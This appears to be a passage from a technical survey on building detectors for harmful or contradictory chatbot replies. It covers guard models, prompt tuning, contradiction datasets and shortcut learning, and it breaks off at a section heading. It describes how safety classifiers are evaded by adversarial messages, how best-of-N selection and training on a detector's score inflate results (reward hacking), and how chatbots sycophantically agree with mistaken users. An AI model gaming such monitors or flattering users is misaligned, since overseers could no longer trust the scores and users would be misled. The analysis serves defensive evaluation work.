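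Zhang and colleagues did not test whether spans make a detector more accurate, since they trained the two models separately. They used the safe alternatives to train a third model to rewrite unsafe replies, which cut the number of flagged replies from four chatbots by 60–68%. Human annotators called 92.6% of replies unsafe before rewriting and 36.5% afterwards. That fell to 9.7% after further training that rewarded the rewriter when the flagging model classified its rewrites as safe.

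Annotators can also write down why something is bad. For *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected 58,137 dialogues in which GPT-3 made objectionable remarks and crowdworkers responded constructively. The workers based their responses on *rules of thumb*, such as "You should look out for others." The team then trained a model, Canary, to write a label for the dialogue so far, followed by any relevant rules of thumb.

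After training on the same dialogues, Canary's best version chose the right label 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for T5, the language model it was built on. The difference came from earlier training on a large collection of moral judgments. Two other versions, first trained on different collections, scored 73.1% and 74.0%. BERT, which produced only a label and no rules, scored 72.8%. So there is little sign that writing the rules improved the labels. Canary's labels classify whether the situation calls for caution or human help, not whether the chatbot's reply is bad.

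The rules were more useful to the chatbot. Human judges preferred the responses GPT-3 wrote with Canary's rules two to three times as often as those it wrote from the dialogue alone. Canary sometimes wrote irrelevant rules. Nearly all the annotators were from the United States, so some of the rules may not suit users elsewhere.

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by continuing to train the same guard models in three ways: on labels alone, on written reasons followed by labels, and with the reasoning moved into the model's internal calculations. The table shows F1 on harmful replies.

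| Model size (parameters) | Labels alone | Written reasons | Internal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.797 |
| 3 billion | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| 8 billion | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

Training on written reasons raised the largest model's score by about one point and lowered the other two models' scores by slightly less. However, all three models had already learned from written reasons before the comparison, so the versions trained on labels alone may have kept some of that benefit. For a developer with a limited budget, reasons and spans are worth collecting if someone will use them to review flags or repair replies. If the only aim is a more accurate detector, the money is probably better spent on more labelled replies.

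### Training with few examples

Fine-tuning a whole language model on a few dozen replies tends to make it memorise them. Mozes and colleagues instead used *prompt tuning*, which puts a short series of adjustable vectors in front of the text, where written instructions would normally go. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss but changes only these vectors. The model then scores a text by comparing the probabilities of two answers, such as "yes" and "no". For PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, the vectors contained only 81,920 numbers.

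The table shows F1 scores on offensive messages from Build it Break it Fix it. Workers wrote the "adversarial" messages to get past a classifier.

| Classifier | Training examples | Standard | Adversarial | Within a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 24,000 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PaLM 62B, examples in its instructions | 6 or 12 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| T5 XXL, prompt-tuned | 80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
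| T5 XXL, prompt-tuned | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| PaLM 62B, prompt-tuned | 80 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PaLM 62B, prompt-tuned | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

With 80 examples, PaLM did about as well as BERT on standard messages and better on the others. T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, failed completely with so few examples. It scored 0.18, the same as a classifier that flagged every message would score, since a tenth of these messages are offensive.

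The work involved more labelling than the 80 examples suggest, because Mozes and colleagues used up to 500 more labelled messages to choose the best version of each classifier. In the comparison with BERT, they also used both a new training method and a much larger model, which has to run on every reply. Still, a small organisation can obtain a few hundred labels, but usually not 24,000.

The same method worked for qualities other than harm. An expert wrote 150 answers to questions on controversial topics, and three experts judged whether each was neutral, well explained and fair to several perspectives. After training on 80 answers, PaLM ranked neutral answers above non-neutral ones 96% of the time, and well-explained answers above those that weren't well explained 88% of the time. The test sets were small, but the results are encouraging for developers who want to detect poor replies as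 well as harmful ones.

### Self-labelled data

In *self-training*, developers who have a few labelled replies and many unlabelled ones train a first classifier on the labelled replies, use it to label the rest, and train a second classifier on both sets. The second classifier sees far more varied wording, but it also learns the first one's mistakes. If the first classifier passes dangerous medical advice because it sounds polite, thousands of such replies will enter the new training set as "acceptable". Keeping only the first classifier's high-confidence labels doesn't solve this, because some of those may also be wrong.

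*SAFECONV* shows how inaccurate a classifier's labels can be. To find dialogues worth annotating, Zhang and colleagues first trained a classifier on online comments translated from English. It was 88% accurate on a test set of such comments. The team then selected 160,000 dialogues that it marked as unsafe, but annotators found nothing unsafe in at least three quarters of them. Because people relabelled every dialogue, the errors only wasted time. If the team had trained on the first classifier's labels, most of its "bad" examples would have been acceptable.

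A large language model makes a better first classifier, but its errors are harder to notice if it also labels the test data. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) used the majority vote of five language models to label replies for both training and testing. If most of the five models misjudge some kind of reply, a detector that learns the same mistake is scored as correct. A few hundred test replies labeled by people would reveal the problem.

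### How current guard models reach a verdict

Recent detectors differ mainly in how they get from a reply to a verdict. The table gives one example of each design.

| Detector | Training data | Parameters | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 127,544 examples with written reasons | 1, 3 or 8 billion | 425–792 ms |
| GLiGuard | WildGuardTrain, a public collection of prompts and replies, with extra labels from GPT-4.1 | 0.3 billion | 26–73 ms |
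| REALGUARD | Same examples as GuardReasoner | 1, 3 or 8 billion | 27–57 ms |
| OutGuard | 2,000 prompts with images, and a chatbot's replies | About 0.7 billion, added to the chatbot | About 210 ms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Amount not published | 21 or 117 billion | Not published |

The times come from different tests and are only roughly comparable. Liu and colleagues timed the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard at 64 ms per item when it processed eight items at once. Zaratiana and colleagues measured 423–486 ms for the same model when it processed one item at a time with different software.

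#### Writing a label

Most guard models generate their verdict as text. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while Qwen3Guard can also output "controversial", and the developer decides how to handle those replies. Short verdicts are fast to generate, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 took 29 ms in tests by Liu and colleagues.

GuardReasoner writes its reasons before the label. In its largest version, they average about 270 tokens and account for most of the 792 ms it takes. ThinkGuard writes the label first, in 38 ms, and can then add an explanation, which takes about 1.5 seconds more. The label arrives sooner, but the explanation can't improve it because it is written afterward.

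A written label also gives developers no threshold to adjust. They can get one by using the probability the model assigns to the label instead. *RePolicy* does this for ShieldGemma but uses the written verdicts of the other guard models.

#### Scoring a list of labels

Zaratiana and colleagues argue that generating text is a wasteful way to choose among a few labels. Their model, GLiGuard, works as follows:

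1. The input begins with a *schema*, a list of tasks and their possible labels, such as "response safety: safe, unsafe". The text to be judged comes after it.
2. An *encoder*, a type of language model that processes a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token, relates every label to every word.
3. A small network gives each label a score based on the encoder's vector for that label.

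GLiGuard can classify several things about a reply in a single pass, including whether it is harmful, what kind of harm it contains and whether it is a refusal. It averaged an F1 of 0.83 on four tests of replies, 0.01 below the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which has over 20 times as many parameters.

The classifier's main weakness is that it reacts to individual words. It flagged "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially", and it missed some harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Developers can choose among the tasks it learned in training, but Zaratiana and colleagues leave testing on other schemas to future work.

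#### Reasoning without words

REALGUARD is designed to keep the benefit of GuardReasoner's reasons without having to write them out. A language model computes a vector called a *hidden state* for each token it processes, and normally uses the latest one to choose the next word. REALGUARD instead feeds that state back in as the next input, and repeats this until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit. Training replaces the written reasons gradually, one task at a time.

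The largest version needs an average of 1.6 such steps. Its F1 on replies was 0.816, compared with 0.810 for GuardReasoner, and it was about 14 times as fast. Because nobody can read a hidden state, Liu and colleagues added a second model that writes an explanation on request, which takes about another quarter of a second. They warn that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision and may not reflect what caused the decision. They have not yet tested REALGUARD on long dialogues.

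#### Using the chatbot's own hidden states

Li and Zhan's detector, OutGuard, uses the hidden states that the chatbot has already computed while producing its reply. The chatbots in the study accept images as well as text. Each of a chatbot's many layers has its own hidden states, and the researchers trained a small classifier for each layer. Since a harmful reply usually contains many harmless words, each classifier learns which tokens to give the most weight. The classifiers that do best on validation data (18 of them for the chatbot LLaVA) then vote on the reply.

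This design needs little training data, but developers need access to the chatbot's internal calculations and have to train new classifiers for each chatbot. It also blocked too many safe cases. On LLaVA, OutGuard wrongly blocked 7% of safe cases in the main test, 21% on new datasets, and 58% when the prompts looked harmful but weren't. The other detectors in the study blocked between 71% and 100% of those last prompts.

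#### Following the developer's policy

A conventional classifier learns the policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means relabelling and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a written policy and the text to be judged, write out their reasoning, and then give a verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI had already built a similar internal tool by rewarding a model when its verdicts matched those of human experts.

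Both models are large. The bigger one, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, has 117 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's download page, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI acknowledges that the models may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power.

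OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave the models several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46% of the texts, compared with 43% for GPT-5 and 52% for OpenAI's internal tool. The test is strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score 48%. The models' written reasoning can also be wrong and may describe rules that are not in the policy.

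A guard model may not follow the policy it is given. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard keeps using its own fixed categories even when the input includes a different policy. The AdaGuard model accepts a developer's policy and names the rules a text breaks, which makes it easier to check whether it applied the right policy.

### When to train a detector

An existing guard model with a written policy is the sensible place to start. OpenAI recommends this approach when the rules change quickly, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, labelled examples are scarce, or good explanations matter more than speed. A company whose chatbot handles a few thousand conversations a day may never need anything else.

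The team should still label a few hundred of its chatbot's real replies, because that is the only way to know how well the guard model works for that chatbot. If the results are poor, the easiest fix is to rewrite the policy. The labeled replies may also be enough to try prompt tuning.

Training a separate detector makes sense in three situations:

- **The system handles a lot of traffic or must respond very quickly.** A small classifier can check every reply for a fraction of the cost.
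- **The rules are stable and the team has plenty of labels.** OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.
- **The mistakes are hard to describe in a policy.** A Diplomacy message can be nonsense because of where the fleets are, and a general guard model may not understand the game well enough to notice.

Teams can also combine the two approaches by having a large guard model label replies and training a small classifier on those labels. This is cheaper than paying annotators, but the small classifier will learn the guard model's errors unless people check a sample of the labels, including those for replies that the guard model marked as acceptable.

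## A worked example: replies that contradict earlier ones

A chatbot tested in 2020 told a user that it was a stay-at-home mom. When the user asked how many kids it had, it answered that it didn't have any yet. The two replies contradict each other, though neither is bad by itself. Researchers have tested detectors for such contradictions at every stage, from collecting examples to choosing what a chatbot sends, and the detectors did worse as the tests came closer to real use.

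### Writing contradictions to order

Nie, Williamson and colleagues built the DECODE dataset for *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020). They gave crowdworkers parts of existing conversations between people. Each worker added one or two messages so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier, and marked the messages it contradicted. Workers first had to label five sample dialogues correctly. Each could write at most 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's habits.

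The workers produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three other people checked about 6,300 of them, and in 4,121 all three saw the contradiction. Those 4,121 went into the validation and test sets, and the remaining 13,592 became training data. In about 15% of the checked dialogues, at most one of the three checkers saw a contradiction, so a similar share of the training examples may have doubtful labels.

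Nie and colleagues then added an equal number of acceptable dialogues from the same sources, with the same spread of lengths. These dialogues ended in ordinary messages that nobody had written for the task. A detector could therefore score well by learning to recognise messages written for the task, whether or not they contradicted anything.

### Two ways to read the dialogue

Both of the team's designs use a classifier $f$ that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second contradicts the first. In most of the experiments, $f$ was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The first design joins all the earlier messages into one long text and compares the last message, $u_n$, with that:

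$$\hat{y} = f([u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}],\, u_n)$$

The second compares the last message with one earlier message at a time, using only the set $S$ of messages by the same speaker, and keeps the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Suppose a speaker has said "I live in Leeds", "I never learned to drive" and "I work nights", and now says "I drove to work this morning". Comparing the new message with each earlier one might give contradiction scores of 0.02, 0.94 and 0.05. If the detector uses the maximum score, 0.94, it flags the message at a threshold of 0.5, and the highest-scoring pair shows which earlier message the new one contradicts. If it used the average, 0.34, it would miss the contradiction.

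Comparing messages in pairs has two drawbacks. It leaves out the other speaker's messages, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. If a user asks "Do you have any pets?" and the chatbot answers "None", a detector needs the question to recognize that a later reply about the chatbot's dog contradicts that answer. Each comparison can also raise a false alarm. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a reply compared with 20 earlier messages would have an 18% chance of being falsely flagged.

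### Removing what the message contradicts

To find out whether the detectors were comparing messages, Nie and colleagues took the contradictory test dialogues and deleted the earlier messages that the last message contradicted. This left 2,011 dialogues whose endings should no longer contradict anything, so a perfect detector would flag none of them. The table gives the accuracy of both designs on this test and on two others, where guessing would score 50%.

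| Test | All earlier messages joined | One earlier message at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues written by people | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| The same contradictions, with the contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |
| Chatbot replies | 70.03% | 84.69% |

The joined design still flagged about two thirds of the endings after the messages they contradicted had been removed. It must have been relying on something else, which Nie and colleagues describe as superficial patterns in the training data. For example, people told to contradict themselves may write blunter or more negative sentences than people who are just chatting. The pairwise design is less prone to this problem, but it still flagged 21.6% of the endings. Some of those flags may have been correct, if workers had failed to mark every message that the ending contradicted.

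The third row of the table is a reason to choose the pairwise design, though a developer who saw only the first row would have picked the joined one. For the test in the third row, crowdworkers talked to a variety of chatbots and marked any reply that contradicted an earlier one. In some conversations, they had instructions to goad the chatbot into contradicting itself. Three other people checked the labels, and the final set had 764 dialogues, half of them ending in a contradiction. The pairwise design scored 8.5 points lower on chatbot contradictions than on human ones, and the joined design scored 27 points lower.

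The test on human writing was also a poor guide to which language model to use. Pairwise detectors built on RoBERTa, Electra and BART all scored 93–94% on it, but 85%, 81% and 79% respectively on chatbot replies. Still, the contradictions people wrote were useful training data. A pairwise detector trained only on general collections of sentence pairs scored 73% on the chatbot replies, compared with 85% after training on DECODE.

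### At natural frequency

Contradictions made up half of that test set but are much rarer in real conversations. When Nie and colleagues ran the pairwise detector over the complete conversations with chatbots, only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictions. The detector's recall was 74.28% and its precision 23.94%. The number of hits follows from the recall, and the number of flags from the precision:

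$$TP = 0.7428 \times 381 \approx 283 \qquad TP + FP = \frac{283}{0.2394} \approx 1{,}182$$

| | Contradictions | Acceptable messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 283 | 899 | 1,182 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 7,653 | 7,751 |
| Total | 381 | 8,552 | 8,933 |

A filter that blocked every flagged message would block more than three acceptable ones for each contradiction it caught. The detector's accuracy is 89%, lower than the 96% it would get by never flagging anything. The joined design did worse, with a precision of 17% and a recall of 50%. Precision could be even lower in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to provoke the chatbot and contradictions are probably rarer.

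The detector was better at comparing chatbots than at judging single messages. Its average score for each chatbot correlated strongly (0.81) with how often people said the chatbot contradicted itself. Averaging over at least 180 messages per chatbot evens out many individual mistakes, so a developer could use such a detector to check whether a new version is more consistent than the last.

### Choosing replies by the detector's score

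False alarms do less damage if the chatbot can offer another reply. Nie and colleagues had the first version of BlenderBot generate several candidate replies for each context and used the detector to choose among them. Half the contexts were points where BlenderBot had contradicted itself, so contradictions were far more common than usual. The table gives the share of chosen replies that the detector flagged and the share that people judged contradictory.

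| How BlenderBot produced the reply | Flagged by the detector | Contradictory according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked by the detector | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Random sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Random sampling, re-ranked by the detector | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Beam search keeps the ten most probable replies, which are often rewordings of each other, so if the detector flags one it tends to flag the rest. Random sampling produced 40 candidates that varied more, and the detector nearly always left at least one unflagged. Measured by the detector, re-ranking helped almost twice as much with random sampling as with beam search, but when people judged the replies, the improvement was about six points with either method.

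Before re-ranking, the detector and the human judges gave similar totals, probably because the detector's false alarms made up for the contradictions it missed. At the recall and false positive rate measured on the complete conversations, it would miss a quarter of the contradictions but still flag 31% of the randomly sampled replies.

Re-ranking removes this balance. It filters out the false alarms along with the contradictions that the detector flags, but leaves the contradictions that the detector misses. If the detector's mistakes were spread evenly, about 12% of the unflagged replies would be contradictions. The actual figure was more than twice that, probably in part because the mistakes are not spread evenly. For example, if a contradiction depends on the user's question, a detector that doesn't take the question as input may miss it in all 40 candidates.

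The search also looks for mistakes. Suppose all 40 candidates contradict the chatbot's earlier messages, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 0.985$$

and the system then sends that reply. Even with a 5% miss rate, the chance would be 87%. A better detector helps, but more candidates work against it.

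The same thing happens whenever a system uses an imperfect score to pick the best of many candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns robots, explains that as the number of candidates grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be one whose score is too high. Choosing at random among several high-scoring candidates helped only modestly there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where true quality falls while the score keeps rising. BlenderBot's case does not fit that definition, because people still found its replies more consistent than before, although the detector's score greatly exaggerated the improvement.

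Developers can also train a model on a detector's score, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes as another cause of the same problem. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for staying in character, as judged by another language model, and reported that inconsistency fell by more than 55%. They measured that drop with the same kind of score they had trained on. People also evaluated the trained model, but on only ten dialogues. Once developers have used a score to choose replies or train a model, they need people or an independent detector to measure how good the replies are.

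### Training on contradictions that models produced

The detector trained on DECODE learned from contradictions that people had written on purpose. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) collected contradictions from eight language models to see whether model-generated contradictions would make better training data. The models included three generations of BlenderBot, OPT-66B and ChatGPT.

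Sato and colleagues looked for contexts likely to lead to contradictions. In a sample of 50 contradictory chatbot replies from Nie and colleagues' conversations, half came after a *follow-up question*, which asks for more about something the chatbot has just said. To find such questions automatically, Sato and colleagues used BlenderBot to estimate how likely a question was with the messages between the original statement and the question removed, and then with only the statement removed. A question that stayed likely in the first case but not in the second was probably a follow-up to that statement.

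Three workers judged each reply. The team labelled it contradictory if at least two saw a contradiction and acceptable if none did. The dataset contains 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 acceptable replies. Among the labelled replies, 58% of those from the second BlenderBot were contradictory, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's.

Sato and colleagues then trained two pairwise detectors based on RoBERTa, one on 16,046 examples from DECODE and the other on the same number of model replies. Half the examples in each set were contradictory and half were acceptable. When they tested on one model's replies, they left that model's replies out of the second detector's training data. The table gives accuracy, as a range where there were several tests.

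| Test | Trained on human contradictions | Trained on model contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people (DECODE) | 0.952 | 0.842 |
| Eight models' replies to follow-up questions | 0.540–0.655 | 0.690–0.800 |
| Seven models' replies to questions from two other datasets | 0.52–0.68 | 0.64–0.82 |
| Nie and colleagues' chatbot replies | 0.749 | 0.787 |

The first detector was excellent on contradictions written by humans but sometimes barely better than guessing on those written by models. More examples of the same kind helped little. After training on nearly twice as much of DECODE, the detector scored 0.565–0.715 on the eight models' replies.

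However, the way the team picked the replies exaggerates the gap. Each model wrote 100 candidates for a context, and the team kept the one that Nie and colleagues' detector scored as most contradictory. This found contradictions efficiently, but it also collected that detector's false alarms. A detector trained on DECODE is therefore especially likely to misjudge the acceptable replies in the dataset. The team used the same procedure for the two other datasets, so the third row of the table has the same bias.

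Only the chatbot replies in the last row are free of it, and there the second detector's lead shrinks to about four points. The detector trained on nearly twice as much of DECODE scored 0.829, better than both. Sato and colleagues suggest this is because DECODE and that test both include conversations between people who have just met. Each model-generated example seems to help more than each human-written one, but a larger set of human-written examples from conversations like those in the test can produce a better detector.

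Neither kind of training data covered both kinds of contradiction. For irrelevant replies, Sai and colleagues trained on human-written and random examples together and got good results on both. The same approach would be worth trying for contradictions.

### How the two kinds of contradiction differ

Some models contradict themselves within a single reply. In Sato and colleagues' collection, OPT-66B said in one reply that it had been to a place before and that it had never visited the country the place was in. One of the researchers checked 50 contradictory replies from each model and found such cases in 8–24% of the replies from seven models, but in none of ChatGPT's. None of 200 contradictions from DECODE had this flaw either. People wrote those when asked to contradict an earlier message, so they had no reason to contradict themselves within the new one.

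Models also mix up the speakers. In one conversation, one speaker had snow all weekend and the other had rain. Plato-2, a chatbot from Baidu, was supposed to answer as the speaker who had snow but said it had enjoyed the cold rain. This mistake is common enough to have its own label in CDConv, a Chinese dataset. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) lists CDConv's three types of contradiction as contradictions within a sentence, confusion of the speakers' roles, and conflicts with the conversation's history.

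A third difference is that models' contradictions are often ambiguous, while people who set out to write a contradiction usually make it obvious. In another conversation, Plato-2 was answering as someone who had just had a promising job interview. It said the interview had gone well because the company had called back to set up an interview. This is a contradiction if there was only one interview, but it makes sense if the company wanted a second.

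Annotators agree less often about contradictions in model replies than in human ones. Sato and colleagues calculated how often, when at least one of three workers saw a contradiction, the other two agreed. The figures were 30.4% for model replies and 78.4% for human ones. The second figure seems to rest on a misprint in the DECODE paper, and the correct counts give about 71%. The gap is still large, but part of it comes from the collection method. The DECODE figure covers only dialogues that workers had written to end in a contradiction, while most of the model replies did not contain one. When most replies are acceptable, more of the cases flagged by one worker will be that worker's mistakes.

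Training on model replies seemed to help with the unclear cases. The workers had split two to one on 51% of the contradictions that only the second detector caught, compared with 43% of those that both detectors caught.

### Tests on newer language models

Large language models can now judge contradictions without being trained on them. For *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 500 of Sato and colleagues' dialogues, half of which had a contradictory reply. In the first method, the model read the dialogue and judged whether the reply contradicted it. In the second, the model split the reply into separate claims and checked each against a list of claims from earlier messages. The last column shows the second method with the full dialogue added. All figures are accuracy.

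| Model | Direct judgement | Claim by claim | Claim by claim, with the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.4% | 54.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.8% | 65.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 50.2% | 58.2% |

GPT-5 did better than both detectors that Sato and colleagues trained, though the tests used different samples. Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing and labeled nearly everything a contradiction. Small models may therefore still need training for this task.

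The results also reverse one of DECODE's findings. RoBERTa was more reliable when it was given one earlier message at a time, but GPT-5 needed the whole dialogue and caught only 15% of the contradictions without it. Lewis and colleagues give the example of two claims, that the speaker's brother lives out of town and that the speaker's brother lives in the city. The speaker could have two brothers, so a careful reader would not call the claims contradictory without seeing the conversation.

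Even a much better detector would still raise many false alarms when contradictions are rare. On this balanced test, GPT-5 had a precision of 91.6% and a recall of 86.8%, so it wrongly flagged about 8% of the acceptable replies. At those rates, it would find about 331 of the 381 contradictions in Nie and colleagues' complete conversations and raise about 684 false alarms, for a precision of 33%. This precision estimate may be too low, because Sato and colleagues' method had selected acceptable replies that looked suspicious.

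Contradictions have probably become rarer since 2020. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 replies from real conversations with chatbots in 2023. Only nine conflicted with the context, a category that also included internally inconsistent replies. But each conversation had just two exchanges, so the chatbots had few chances to contradict themselves.

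Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, studied longer conversations, mostly meetings and debates. Using o4-mini as the judge, they counted an average of 0.17 contradictions per 30 messages between people and none when GPT-4.1 played all the speakers. But in a check on 36 conversations, o4-mini's counts for each conversation hardly correlated with people's counts (0.04). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 did somewhat better, at 0.29 and 0.11. The five human annotators also barely agreed with each other (0.21), and each found only about six contradictions in 1,080 messages. With so few cases and so little agreement, it is hard to say how well any detector finds natural contradictions.

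Natural examples are scarce, so researchers still have contradictions written on request, but now by models. *RankJudge* (2026) instructs a model to contradict an earlier answer subtly, for example by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors", and to avoid obvious reversals. This should produce harder examples than DECODE's. But Ren and colleagues argue that errors produced on request inevitably differ from those in real use, and a detector's score on them may again overstate its performance in practice.

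Current chatbots also contradict themselves by agreeing with users who are mistaken, a kind of contradiction that neither DECODE nor Sato and colleagues set out to collect. *MultiChallenge* (2025) includes a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to set up an e-reader and says to register it after connecting to the wifi. The user later says that the e-reader is connected and that the only thing left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models tested agreed, although this skips the registration step. A reply such as "Yes, that's right!" contradicts the chatbot's earlier instructions only when read together with the user's message, so a detector that compares only the chatbot's own messages would miss it.

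## Making the detector judge the reply and not the prompt

Some of the contradiction detectors trained on DECODE kept flagging messages after Nie and colleagues had deleted everything those messages contradicted. Similarly, if nearly all the bad replies in a training set answer harmful prompts, a detector of harmful replies can do well by judging only the prompt. The detector is then using a *shortcut*, a feature that goes along with the label in the training data but isn't what makes a reply bad.

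A detector that judges the prompt instead of the reply blocks a polite refusal because the request was harmful, and it passes dangerous advice because the question was harmless. The first mistake could be very common, since Mishra and colleagues found that at least 93% of replies to malicious prompts were safe.

Lenin and colleagues describe the problem in unusual detail because they built a detector that used the prompt as a shortcut, and then tried to correct this. Their detector, HaloGuard 2.0, scores a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, which makes the shortcut more likely.

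### Scoring each token

HaloGuard 2.0 scores the reply after every token, so an application can stop a reply partway through. The score $p_t$ estimates the probability that the reply is already bad at token $t$, given the prompt and the reply so far.

To train such a detector, developers need a label for every token. Lenin and colleagues derive these labels from the *onset*, where the first harmful passage begins. Suppose a user asks why a smoke alarm keeps beeping, and the chatbot answers, "The battery is low. Take it out and leave it out." The onset is the word "leave". Tokens before it get the label 0 (acceptable), and the rest get 1 (bad).

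The loss is the usual cross-entropy, calculated at each token and then averaged with weights:

$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t \left[-y_t \ln p_t - (1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t)\right]}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token's label. In the first round of training, the weight $w_t$ was 5 for tokens within 16 tokens of the onset and 1 for all others. In a 100-token reply with its onset at token 41, the 33 tokens around the onset carry 71% of the total weight, so training mostly teaches the detector when to react. A reply that is bad from its first token has no change from acceptable to bad, so all its tokens have a weight of 1.

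A stopping rule turns the scores into a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 flags the reply at the first token where

$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad\text{or}\quad \left(p_{t-1} \ge 0.70 \text{ and } p_t \ge 0.70\right)$$

The table applies this rule to three invented replies.

| Reply | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Not flagged |
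| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Flagged at token 4 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 | (ended) | (ended) | Flagged at token 2 |

Reply A has one suspicious token, and a single threshold of 0.80 would have stopped it. Reply B drifts into harm, and two fairly high scores in a row are enough to flag it. One very high score flags Reply C, and the lower score that follows doesn't cancel the flag. A rule that required five high scores in a row would ignore the suspicious token in A, but it couldn't flag C, which is only three tokens long.

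Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that could flag a harmful reply of one to three tokens. Such replies are rare in public tests, so a rule that missed them all could still have a good average score. Their multilingual version doesn't meet this requirement, because it needs three scores in a row of at least 0.675. Other developers use different thresholds for different situations. The detector in *PGuard* (2026) has separate thresholds for each category of harm, for prompts and replies, and for inputs with and without images.

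### How the detector came to rely on the prompt

The first training set had 478,532 replies, generated from the written rules of HaloGuard 1.0. Of the 144,721 bad replies, 141,599 were harmful from the first token.

When a detector scores the first token of a reply, it has only the prompt and perhaps a word such as "Sure" or "I". In 98% of the bad replies, that token was already labeled "bad", so training rewarded the detector for predicting harm mostly from the prompt.

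The detector could not classify every reply correctly from the prompt alone, because at least 119,000 of the 264,059 training replies to harmful prompts were acceptable. But the prompt was still a strong clue. If nearly all the bad replies were to harmful prompts, as seems likely, more than half of the replies to harmful prompts were bad and almost none of the others were.

Many other collections probably encourage the same shortcut. Models that answer a harmful request tend to start answering immediately. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, notes that most unsafe replies in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start.

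#### Testing with matched pairs

Ordinary tests may not reveal that a detector relies on the prompt, because the prompt often predicts the label in the test data too. Lenin and colleagues therefore used *matched pairs*, each with one acceptable and one bad reply to the same prompt, alike in topic, wording and length. An acceptable partner for the bad smoke alarm reply would be "The battery is low. Take it out and put in a new one." Because the prompt is the same, a detector can tell the two apart only by using the reply.

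In each of the test's 332 pairs, the bad reply began acceptably and turned harmful partway through. The table gives the results for the detector trained on the first set.

| What the detector flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the bad reply (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both replies | 45.8% |
| Neither reply | 40.4% |
| Only the acceptable reply | 0% |

Lenin and colleagues argue that a detector that used the replies would sometimes get a pair backwards, so they treat the count of zero as evidence of the shortcut. This argument is weak, since a very accurate detector that used the replies would never get a pair backwards either. The detector separated 46 pairs and was right every time, so its judgments must have depended partly on the replies.

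Other results are stronger evidence that the detector was judging the prompt. It gave both replies the same verdict in 86% of pairs. When it flagged a bad reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harmful content began. In a later version of the detector, 37.4% of the false positives on public benchmarks came within the first three tokens. That version's score at the first token was 0.59 for acceptable replies that it went on to flag and 0.24 for those it did not. Most of this difference must come from the prompt, because the first word of a reply can give only a small hint of what follows.

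The test may still exaggerate how much the detector relies on the shortcut. The training set contained only 3,122 bad replies with an acceptable opening, the kind used in the test. In some of the pairs where the detector flagged neither reply, it may have failed to recognise harm that started late rather than relied on the shortcut.

### Repairing the training data

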